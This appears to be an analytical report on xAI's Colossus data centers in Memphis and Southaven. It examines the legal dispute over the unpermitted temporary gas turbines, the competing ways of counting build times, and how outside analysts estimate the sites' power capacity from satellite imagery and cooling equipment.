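xAI instead brought turbines to the former power station site in Southaven, Mississippi, and sent the electricity across the state line. On 25 July 2025 it asked the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) whether the turbines needed permits, and four days later MDEQ answered that they did not. Three turbines were on the site by 1 August, according to NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization later filed against xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech. The complaint draws on emails between xAI's consultants and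 MDEQ, and is the most detailed account of the first months.

Eighteen turbines stood on the site by 31 October, twelve days after the satellite image that Epoch matches to the first full cluster. Thermal photographs from that day show at least nine of them running. Nine turbines of those types could generate roughly 150 to 180 megawatts, depending on whose ratings are used, while the cluster and its cooling would need about 235 megawatts at full load. The photographs may have missed some running turbines, batteries could have covered a short gap, or the cluster may not have been working at full power that day.

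xAI kept adding turbines. There were 27 by early January 2026, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. When the NAACP sued in April, Cleanview reports, the groups behind the suit believed there were 33, and MDEQ then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. By July the state's count was 69, and Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, gives their capacity as about 1,775 megawatts.

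Mississippi issued an air permit on 10 March 2026 for a permanent plant of 41 turbines in Southaven, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The permit does not cover the trailer-mounted turbines already running there. In May, xAI had not yet installed any of the permitted turbines.

Colossus II depends almost entirely on temporary power. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines in May, xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. In August, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026), xAI told the court that Grok would "largely cease to function". xAI has an incentive to stress the harm of a shutdown, but the claim is credible for Colossus II because no other power supply is on record. Colossus 1 could keep most of its chips running on grid power.

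### Did the turbines need permits?

The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction starts on a major source of air pollution. In an area like Southaven's county, a major source is one that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The applicant has to model the effect on air quality and use the best available pollution controls, and the public gets a chance to comment. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. If the rule applies to them, xAI needed this permit before it installed any of them.

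Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources. In its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), MDEQ reasoned that the turbines were "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer and "temporary" because each would remain for less than twelve months. xAI argues that it relied on this answer, which is a serious point in its favor because it asked the responsible regulator in writing before the turbines arrived. The state has also defended its decision in court, arguing that the lawsuit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment (Hardiman, *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*).

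The NAACP, which the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice represent, replies that a turbine on a trailer is still a stationary source. Mobile sources in the Clean Air Act are machines such as cars, trains and construction equipment, which pollute as they move. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The state's list of exemptions includes mobile sources but not temporary ones. The NAACP also points to the concrete pads, transformers and gas lines at Southaven as signs that the plant is meant to stay.

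In January 2026 the EPA repeated its definition in a new rule on turbine emissions. This helps the NAACP, but Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that the rule sets emission standards, and that the parties may disagree about whether it also determines who needs a permit before construction. The NAACP still has the better textual argument, since it is hard to see how a machine that weighs more than 100 tons and never moves while running is a mobile source.

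The Justice Department sided with xAI on 15 June 2026, asking the court to let it join the case and then dismiss it. It argued that the executive branch decides how to enforce federal law and that the military depends on Grok. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join but could not end the suit on its own. An appeals court had refused to pause the case shortly before her ruling, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 23 October the department asked Brown to declare that the suit cannot go ahead over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

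A week later, on 30 October, Brown refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI otherwise but held that the agency's view did not bind the court. The ruling removes xAI's main defense, but it does not establish that the company broke the law or set any penalty.

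On 30 July 2026 Mississippi agreed with xAI on a schedule for retiring the turbines. News From The States reports that 13 of them may run beyond their original twelve months, three by as much as five months. MDEQ had made the exemption conditional on the turbines staying for less than a year, so relaxing that limit weakens the case for the exemption. All 69 turbines are due to be gone by July 2027, according to a company statement in the Memphis Flyer.

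The permanent plant is in a stronger legal position. Opponents appealed its permit in April, but the state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). That decision does not settle the lawsuit over the temporary turbines, because under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse earlier violations. The court had postponed its August hearing on the emergency order, and no ruling on the order had been reported by early December.

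The money at stake helps explain why xAI took the legal risk. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 210-megawatt first cluster would bring in roughly $6 million to $7 million a day, so even a large fine might cost less than waiting. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more damaging. SpaceX told investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

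### Two build times for the same cluster

A build that runs on temporary power needs one build time to first power from any source and another to a permanent supply with all its permits. Both should refer to the same computing capacity. Colossus 1 always had a few megawatts, so the useful date for first power is when the supply could run the claimed capacity. The table counts from 3 May 2024, the start date implied by Musk's 122-day figure.

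| Capacity at Colossus 1 | Power from any source | Permanent, fully permitted supply |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 chips | 122 days (2 September 2024) | 363 days (1 May 2025) |
| 200,000 chips | 290 days (17 February 2025) | 424 to 649 days (July 2025 to February 2026) |

The 363 days end when the first new substation could supply 150 megawatts, about 97 percent of what the first 100,000 chips needed. Like the Chamber, this count assigns the grid power to the first phase, although by then the site had twice as many chips and used turbines to power the rest. The date is less certain for all 200,000 chips. The grid and the 15 permitted turbines could together have powered them from July 2025, if all 15 were already installed. The later date is when Epoch's images show the second substation connected.

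Chips run just as fast on generator power, so 122 days is still the right measure of how long xAI took to get its computing capacity. The 363-day figure is a better comparison with SpaceX's two-year benchmark, because conventional data centers normally open on permanent power. By that comparison, xAI took about half the usual time rather than a sixth, which is still fast but much less remarkable.

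Generators can have saved at most 241 days on the first cluster, the difference between the two figures. The Memphis utility delivered 150 megawatts within a year, whereas in a market with a five-year wait for grid power, generators would have saved far more time. If the 50-megawatt upgrade arrived as planned, xAI could have run up to a third of the chips on grid power before the 150 megawatts arrived.

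Without generators, reusing the old factory would have saved xAI almost no time, because a project with a new shell would have taken an estimated 226 to 271 days and the substation was not ready until day 363. The time saved by reusing a building therefore cannot simply be added to the time saved by temporary power.

So far, Colossus II has only the first of the two build times. Its first cluster was running 226 days after xAI bought the warehouse, if Epoch's date is right. If xAI had waited for the March 2026 permit, it could not have begun installing the permanent turbines until day 368. Our Tupelo reports from court documents that the permanent plant should be finished in early 2027, at least 665 days after the purchase.

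Even then, the plant may be too small. Epoch's estimates for June 2026 imply that Colossus II needed nearly 1.1 gigawatts with cooling, and Minihard would bring the total to about 1.5. The 41 permitted turbines can supply only 1.2 gigawatts. xAI has ordered five much larger turbines that are not among the 41, with a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Unless those turbines or a grid connection arrives in time, xAI will have to shut down some chips when the last trailers leave in July 2027, or ask to keep the trailers longer.

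## When the count of days ends: first training run, partial capacity and full operation

Musk wrote on 2 September 2024 that his team had brought Colossus "online", and SpaceX uses the same word for its build times in the prospectus. Neither defines it. An electrician might call a data hall online once its racks have power, and a researcher only once they can run a training job. Counted from the same start date, the build time for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 ranges from 80 to 363 days, depending on the end event used.

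### The possible end events

A company can stop the count at any of these points, which usually come in this order:

1. First power: electricity reaches some of the computing equipment.
2. First training job: some of the chips start real work. For a training cluster, this is first operation.
3. All chips installed: every rack in the claim is in place and wired, whether or not it can run yet.
4. All chips powered at once: the power supply and cooling can carry every chip under load at the same moment.
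5. One job across all chips: the whole cluster works on a single training run.
6. Steady productive use: the cluster does useful work week after week, despite routine failures and maintenance.

Full operation requires power and work for every chip, but the chips can be working on separate jobs.

After the first job, how fast the cluster grows depends on chip deliveries and how quickly crews can connect the racks. Installed chips may sit idle until enough power is available. An operator short of power can also cap what each chip draws, which lets more chips run at once but makes each one slower. A cluster can therefore have every chip switched on and still run below its rated speed.

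Running one job across all the chips is harder still. In a typical large training run, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can continue. One dead chip or bad cable can hold up the whole run. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the server and cabling, fails once every five years on average. A hall of 25,000 chips would then have about 14 failures a day, and a cluster of 100,000 would have about 55, or one every 26 minutes. Engineers save copies of the half-trained model so that they can restart from the latest one, but they still have to find each fault and work around it quickly. They can practice some of this only once all the racks are running.

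### How many chips were running at Colossus 1

When Musk announced the first training run on 22 July 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis initially thought it was impossible. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center" with gargantuan portable* (2024) follows his reasoning. Patel wrote that the site was drawing only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 GPUs. He then looked at satellite images and found 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each. With the 8 megawatts available from the grid, that made

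14 × 2.5 + 8 = 43 megawatts.

Patel judged 43 megawatts to be enough for one group of 32,000 GPUs "if you're limiting power some". By his own estimate of 155 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs, it would run about 28,000 at full power, so running all 32,000 would require capping their power. He expected a grid upgrade to 50 megawatts to allow a second group of the same size. He wrote that xAI would need either more generators or a substation that was ahead of schedule to run all 100,000.

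Data Center Dynamics reported the 32,000 as the number of GPUs xAI had at the time, with the rest due by the fourth quarter. That goes a little further than Patel, who had calculated how many chips the power could support but could not see how many were running. Musk wrote that 100,000 chips were on the network, but did not specify how many were training. Tom's Hardware nevertheless reported that training had begun on all 100,000, which would have needed more than three times the power that Patel could find.

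Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100s and 35 megawatts of IT power on 11 August, which is the size of one of the four data halls. With cooling and other overhead, the load would have been about 39 megawatts, just below Patel's 43. Patel's estimate is based on the generators and Epoch's relies heavily on cooling equipment, so their agreement is good evidence that only a quarter to a third of the cluster could run in the first weeks.

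The numbers for 2 September are less certain. Epoch gives 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts for that day, but that is the date of Musk's post and Epoch uses company disclosures, so the estimate is probably not independent of his claim. The estimate would also mean that xAI brought 75,000 chips into operation in 22 days, or about 3,400 a day, after averaging about 640 a day since the first rack arrived. By Epoch's estimates, xAI added chips almost that fast at Colossus II in spring 2026, but by then it had two more years of practice and a much larger power plant.

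Two people who knew about xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity told The Information at the time that they believed fewer than half the chips were running, largely because of constraints on power or networking gear. Later that week, The Information wrote that Musk's claim to have completed the cluster in four months "may or may not be completely true".

The power supply makes their doubts plausible. The grid provided 8 to 50 megawatts and the generators Patel had counted in July provided 35, together enough to run 28,000 to 55,000 chips at full power. xAI also brought in larger generators, and Glenn Lockwood, who keeps detailed public notes on supercomputers, lists at least one 16-megawatt turbine at the site. Covering the rest of the load would have taken five to seven turbines of that size, so xAI could have had enough power by early September only if several of them were already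 working.

The best date for full operation comes from a report by the news outlet Semafor at the end of that month. Citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, Semafor reported that xAI had brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time during the week of 27 September. Such people often have a reason to present the company well, but their account is less favorable to xAI than Musk's, because it implies that the chips had not all been running together when he announced the cluster three weeks earlier. Their account also fits what The Information had heard.

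Kennedy visited the site twice. In August it was still under construction, and he watched the lights on the racks change color as they came on. On his later visit all four halls were "up and running", and he could not open a server because the machines were running training jobs. Kennedy's tour was sponsored, but his firsthand account supports Semafor's report that xAI got the whole cluster working that fall.

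Most likely, xAI had installed most or all of the chips by 2 September and was running some of them, then reached full operation about three and a half weeks later. The table gives the number of days from 3 May 2024 to each end event.

| End event at Colossus 1 | Date | Days from 3 May 2024 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training job | 22 July 2024 | 80 | Musk's post |
| One hall's worth of chips running | by 11 August 2024 | 100 | Epoch AI's estimate |
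| 100,000 chips "online" | 2 September 2024 | 122 | Musk's post |
| 100,000 chips running at the same time | 23–27 September 2024 | 143–147 | Semafor's unnamed sources |
| 150 megawatts of permanent grid power | 1 May 2025 | 363 | Greater Memphis Chamber |

If Semafor is right, Musk's figure understates the time to full operation by about 15 percent. That is a modest exaggeration, and much smaller than the error of comparing a retrofit with new construction.

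The difference matters more for Musk's claim, first made in July, that Colossus was the most powerful AI training cluster in the world. In its history of record sites, Epoch AI credits Google's Papillion data center with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s on 11 August 2024. Google may not have used all of those chips as a single cluster, but a site running about 30,000 H100s was probably still not the world's most powerful. Colossus needed more than 80,000 working chips to take the record.

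### What the 19 days measure

Nvidia's figure of 19 days runs from the first rack on the floor to the start of training. It includes connecting some racks, loading the software and starting a job. It excludes the installation of most of the chips, as well as the work on the building, cooling plant and generators, which had to be far enough along before the racks arrived.

The power supply limits how much xAI could have finished in that time. If at most 28,000 to 32,000 GPUs could run on 22 July, the first job used no more than about 500 racks and may have used far fewer. Connecting 500 racks in 19 days would have meant about 26 a day, compared with 82 a day for the whole cluster.

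Huang contrasted the 19 days with the year that others need to get such a machine working once the equipment has arrived. That year presumably ends with the whole supercomputer in use. The comparable period at Colossus, from the first rack to the week when all 100,000 chips were on, was 82 to 86 days. xAI therefore took a bit less than a quarter of Huang's year, whereas 19 days would be about a twentieth. Going from bare floor to 100,000 working chips in 12 weeks is still the most impressive part of the project, and it is strange that Nvidia and xAI advertised a number that covers so much less.

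### The 92-day doubling

Hetzner reported in September 2024 that Musk expected to double the cluster within a few months, and xAI later said the doubling had taken 92 days. If the count started on 2 September, the date of Musk's post, the 92 days would have ended on 3 December 2024. Epoch dates the 200,000 GPUs to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the post.

Epoch's date could be too late. It comes largely from what Musk and xAI said around the launch of Grok 3, and the chips may have been running for some time before that. But the date is unlikely to be 76 days too late, because xAI's own timeline also puts the doubling in February.

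The two would be consistent if xAI had installed the second 100,000 chips by 3 December but could not run them all. That pace of installation is believable. xAI had taken 61 days to go from the first rack to a cluster that Musk called online, so 92 days would have been ample for another 100,000 chips. Powering them was harder because they needed roughly another 155 megawatts. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the Memphis utility was still working to meet xAI's initial power requests when the company announced the expansion. Nearly all the extra power had to come from turbines, and the racks could easily have been in place before the turbines were.

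The other possibility is that xAI started counting later. If the 92 days ended on 17 February, they began on 17 November. If xAI broke ground on 3 May, its timeline implies that they ran from 3 November to 3 February. Either way, the count would leave out at least two months of earlier work preparing the space. Kennedy's article, which Supermicro dated December 2024, describes expansion work "moving rapidly" while the first four halls were running. He may have visited weeks before that date, so the article is only weak evidence that the work continued past 3 December.

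It seems more likely that the count started late. That agrees with xAI's timeline and would match the 91-day and 64-day counts for Colossus II, which probably began when racks arrived or fit-out started. If so, the final stage took 92 days.

The choice of end point also affects whether the second half of Colossus 1 looks faster to build than the first. By xAI's numbers, the second 100,000 chips took a quarter less time than the first (92 days against 122). Measured from full operation of the first cluster to 17 February, Epoch's date for the second, they took 143 to 147 days, about as long as the first 100,000 took from 3 May. The second half may have come into use somewhat before 17 February, so it could still have been faster. xAI already had a site, a workforce and a working design, but these probably saved less time than its advertised figures suggest.

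It is also unclear whether all 200,000 GPUs were working together by then. Epoch quotes xAI as saying on 17 February that it was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". Epoch counted 150,000 H100s and 50,000 newer H200s at the site, so the largest jobs may have used the H100s and few of the H200s. The phrase could also mean that several jobs together used that many GPUs.

If the 150,000-GPU figure describes a single job, it is evidence against a rumor Lockwood recorded that the original cluster's four halls were not designed to run as one system, because a job that size would fill six such halls. The rumor might still have been true in 2024. The Information reported in September of that year that no other company had connected 100,000 GPUs so that they acted like a single computer, and attributed this to the limits of networking technology. Musk's post about a single network shows only that the chips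 were connected, which is much easier than keeping all of them busy on one training run.

### What companies mean by "operational"

Company documents rarely make clear which end event applies. The glossary in SpaceX's prospectus does not define "online". It does define "gigawatt-scale", as infrastructure "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a site could qualify on its design before it had drawn anything close to a gigawatt. The prospectus also uses the phrase "time to useful tokens" (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). That would be a good end event for investors, because it marks when the chips begin to produce something, but SpaceX uses the phrase to argue for data centers in orbit and gives no such figure for Memphis.

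Other reports tie "operational" to the power supply. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* called the first phase fully operational only when its permanent substation opened on 1 May 2025, at least seven months after all of the first 100,000 chips were running. A utility engineer might reasonably prefer this date, but using it to estimate when xAI could train a larger model would give an answer at least seven months too late.

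SemiAnalysis counts data center capacity as ready once chips can be installed. Ontiveros and colleagues note under one of their charts that "there is a lag between Datacenter operational and GPUs operational". At Colossus II, their count of installed cooling reached 200 megawatts 58 days before the date of the image that Epoch matches to the first full cluster. They did not expect large-scale training until early 2026, partly because xAI still had to raise the money for the GPUs it planned to install. A chart of data center capacity can therefore show capacity months before a company can use it for computing.

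Contracts to rent out chips provide another possible end date for the count, the day the customer starts paying the full fee. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at both Memphis sites to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's filing: $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. Google signed a similar agreement on 5 June for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Robonomics' *SpaceX* (2026) quotes a fee of $920 million a month from October, with a reduced fee until then as SpaceX makes more capacity available.

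Google therefore had 110,000 GPUs under contract 118 days before it owed the full price for them. A company that reports contracted capacity could count them all in June, while one that reports capacity in service should count only those it has handed over. The fee schedule is useful evidence because a customer has good reason to object to paying for chips it cannot use. But it is only a schedule, and the quoted terms do not give the number of GPUs delivered each month. The ramp also may not have involved construction, since SpaceX may have needed the time to move its own work off chips that were already running.

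### Use after completion

A finished cluster can sit partly idle, so low use later does not prove that the company finished it late. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A power reading below the maximum is therefore poor evidence that chips are missing.

xAI seems to have had more slack than most. The Information reported in 2026 that the company's model FLOPs utilization had recently been about 11 percent, citing someone who had seen an internal memo. This measure compares the arithmetic that goes into a model with the most that the chips could have done in the same time. A researcher at a rival firm called 11 percent appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to exceed 40 percent. xAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the time. At 11 percent, they did as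 much useful arithmetic as

500,000 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40 = 137,500

At 11 percent utilization, xAI's GPUs did about as much work as a little over a quarter of them would have done at 40 percent. The figure covers all of xAI's chips, and Colossus 1 had less than half of them, so its own rate could have been higher or lower. Chips that are running also lose time while they wait for data or for one another, so the figure does not mean that 89 percent of them were off. The Information also notes that training comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results.

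Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus 1 itself may have had more capacity than Grok's users required before Anthropic rented it. It also claims in its headline that the mix of chip generations made the machine unsuitable for training Grok. By the time of the rental, xAI had added about 30,000 newer Blackwell GPUs to the H100s and H200s, and in a job where all chips work in step, the slower ones hold back the faster ones. These would be problems of demand and design, with no bearing on whether xAI had the first 100,000 chips running in September 2024.

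In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which its announcement put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch assumes that Anthropic had begun using it by 1 June. If the count for Colossus 1 ended only when the whole site had steady work, it might have to run until then, about 760 days after 3 May 2024. That count would mostly measure how long it took to find enough work for the chips. Steady use is therefore a poor end point for a build time, though it ultimately matters most to anyone paying for the machine.

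Full operation can also be temporary. By Epoch's estimates, Colossus 1 reached the equivalent of 276,000 H100s in July 2025 and fell to 209,000 by 17 September, because xAI had removed some of the chillers while adding large cooling towers. Epoch restores the full figure from 7 November because it expected a new substation to be supplying the building by then. xAI could probably run only about three quarters of the completed cluster for at least seven weeks.

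## How outsiders date and size a build

Most independent dates and capacities for the Memphis sites come from people who have never been inside them. Epoch AI, which supplies many of them, relies on satellite images, permits and company statements, and it publishes its method and estimated errors. The method is accurate enough to reveal a large exaggeration, such as Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus II was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. It is much less useful for timing a build of two or three months, because little of the work is visible from above.

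### Dating a build from images

Epoch AI compares construction times by dating three milestones. The first is the start of construction, marked by the earliest land clearing or building work that appears in an image or a local permit. The second is first operation, marked by the first sign of electrical load or computing, which Epoch infers from official documents or from an image of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. The third is when the site's facility power first reaches a gigawatt.

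Outsiders usually have to assume when a facility began operating, because satellite images don't show the racks under its roof. By default, Epoch assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is completed, which allows time for fit-out, rack installation and networking. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch postpones the date until it has evidence of both.

The roof of Minihard, the new building beside Colossus II, was half finished on 15 June 2026, and Musk appeared to acknowledge the building's completion on 30 July. Adding the default 150 days to each date puts first operation between 12 November and 27 December, a fairly wide range. Baxtel's directory already listed the data center as fully operational in November, so xAI probably took less than 150 days, though perhaps not much less. The default doesn't work for Colossus or the first warehouse at Colossus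 II, whose roofs were finished before xAI arrived, so Epoch has to rely on the cooling and power equipment instead.

Images also only place an event between two dates. If a row of chillers is missing from one image and present in the next, crews installed it sometime between the two, and the date of the second image is only the latest possible date. A build time calculated from images is therefore a range. The shortest possible build time is from the latest possible start to the earliest possible finish, and the longest is from the earliest possible start to the latest possible finish.

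The width of the range depends on the images available. Low-resolution images show cleared land and new roofs, and come about every three days, weather permitting. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or less, and images that sharp are sporadic. For the first cluster at Colossus II, the start of land clearing is uncertain by about three days. If the cluster needed its turbines, the end could fall anywhere in the 41 days between the sharp images of 8 September and 19 October 2025, which gives a build time from land clearing of 192 to 236 days.

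### Sizing a build from its cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside gives a rough idea of how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* works through the example of a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch estimates cooling capacity from the type of unit and features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The estimate for the seven towers is 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts each.

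Epoch could check this result against a permit, which states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted capacity is

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts.

The estimate from the image is within 1 percent of that.

Two more formulas convert cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

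Facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights. Epoch normally assumes a peak power usage effectiveness (the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity) of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and facility power, so the Omaha building's 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity implies between 175 megawatts (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 megawatts of IT power, provided that Google did not install spare towers.

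If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it uses a different formula, which it considers more trustworthy. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power each chip needs, then by 1.14 to cover the rest of the computing equipment.

In theory, the true cooling capacity could be up to twice the estimate or as little as half of it, depending on fan speed, which an image cannot show. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where the true capacity was known. In other cases, Epoch could only compare its estimates with other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips. It at first reported that these differed by a factor of 1.5 or less. It now reports that the model gives between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value, and that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The improvement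 is partly circular, because Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's cooling tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not yet work for them.

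### The gigawatt claim at Colossus II

Musk announced on 17 January 2026 that Colossus II was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He said its power consumption would rise to 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Two days later, Epoch AI posted on X that the site was running but would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the installed cooling at about 350 megawatts. Epoch wrote that the site could not run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs, the number xAI had advertised, at full power even in winter.

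Even if Epoch's estimate of 350 megawatts were off by a factor of two, the largest error it allows for, the site's capacity would be 700 megawatts, still below Musk's claim. The power supply was also too small to support the claim, since the site had no grid connection and the 27 turbines across the state line had a capacity of about half a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis' *From Tokens to Burgers* separately estimated from satellite images and cooling equipment that the site was approaching 400 megawatts of IT capacity. That supports Epoch's estimate, although an error in reading the cooling equipment could affect both.

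SpaceX's prospectus, published four and a half months later, lists two Colossus II clusters as online, with 210 and 220 megawatts of compute power, for a total of 430 megawatts. It places another 400 megawatts or more in the "next phase of expansion". The second cluster was probably not running when Musk made his claim. The promised rise to 1.5 gigawatts by April suggests that he meant a level the site had already reached, though he may have been describing what it was designed to become, which would fit the prospectus's loose definition of "gigawatt-scale".

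The table follows the site's capacity through Epoch's estimates.

| Date | Evidence | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; turbines not fully connected | none |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines look connected; matched to SpaceX's first cluster | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | More chillers, batteries and turbines; new dry coolers almost complete | 239 MW |
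| 6 April 2026 | First dry cooler array working; matched to SpaceX's second cluster | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW |
| 6 November 2026 | Epoch's ranking of sites by power | 946 MW |
| End of November 2026 | Epoch's overview of all sites | 1,246 MW |
| 25 February 2027 | Forecast, with the third building complete | 1,531 MW |

The estimates for October to June draw on SpaceX's own figures. Epoch AI takes "compute power" in the prospectus to mean the power of the GPU servers alone. Multiplying SpaceX's 210, 430 and 830 megawatts by Epoch's factor of 1.14 gives 239, 490 and 946 megawatts, exactly the figures in the table. Epoch used the images to date the clusters and to check that the site could support them. For June, the cooling and the turbines each supported slightly less than 946 megawatts, but the difference is well within the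 method's error. The estimates are therefore good evidence that SpaceX's capacities are plausible, but not a second measurement of them. The January figure of 350 megawatts is a better check on the company because it predates the prospectus.

Epoch's two figures for January are 350 megawatts of cooling that xAI had installed and 239 megawatts of IT power for the chips that Epoch believes were running. One would expect this difference during construction, because xAI was putting in cooling for the second cluster well before that cluster came online.

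Epoch AI's two figures for November are harder to reconcile. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranks Colossus II second with 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site with 1,037. By the end of the month, Epoch's overview ranked Colossus II first with 1,246 megawatts and still gave New Carlisle 1,037. Epoch had most likely added part of the third building, since the extra 300 megawatts is about half of what it expected that building to provide. The chips need not have started running in November, because the increase may only reflect when Epoch processed new evidence. Adding Colossus 1's 340 megawatts to the higher figure gives almost 1.6 gigawatts for the two Memphis sites, close to the 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity that SpaceX reported for 30 September.

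The overview also describes the site as "drawing" 1,246 megawatts, but that figure is the site's capacity, not its measured power use. Data centers normally run well below capacity.

The date the site reached a gigawatt depends on which power is measured. Measured by facility power, which Epoch uses for this milestone, it crossed the threshold between the images of 6 April and 15 June, or 79 to 149 days after Musk's announcement. Measured by IT power, it crossed between 15 June and the end of November. Epoch's forecast of May was therefore sound, but its first forecast was at least five weeks too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that the site would pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, and Epoch noted at the time that xAI was projecting a 12-month build. Epoch's method is better for determining what a company has built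 than for correcting an optimistic schedule.

### What other evidence can and cannot show

Satellite images are most useful for checking a company's claims about outdoor work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. In April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but no obvious reading of the phrase fits the building's state in April.

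The same report cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much power they use. Colossus II largely supports their view on chips, because Epoch got its exact counts from SpaceX. The January power estimate shows that images can be informative even with a wide margin of error. The report's author, who worked on Epoch's database, is more optimistic than Heim and Pilz but also treats such estimates as approximations. For Colossus 1, Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

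Utility documents are more precise about power from the grid. In July 2024, the Memphis utility labeled two substations at Colossus 1 on a satellite image, an 8-megawatt substation and a future 150-megawatt one. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the 150-megawatt one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, and the utility's plans confirmed this. But these documents do not cover electricity that a company generates itself, which has been almost all of the supply at Colossus II.

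On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that Colossus II was being connected to TVA's 500-kilovolt network for almost a gigawatt of additional power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found that TVA had not stated a capacity, date or transmission line, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Musk's post is the only evidence for the gigawatt until TVA publishes details or a large substation appears in an image.

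Air permits list generators and their capacities, often with building plans and an address, so they can show a project's intended size before much of it is built. Epoch also uses the backup generators in a permit to estimate a site's peak power, though backup capacity at the largest AI data centers is increasingly well below the peak. Permits are a poor guide to dates if a company installs its equipment first. In a letter to Musk, Pallone (2026), a senior Democratic congressman, complained that many turbines in Memphis and Southaven had come online without any air permits. Anyone relying on permits alone would have missed this power supply, which made the fast builds possible. Mississippi's permit for Southaven, by contrast, covered 41 turbines that xAI had not yet installed.

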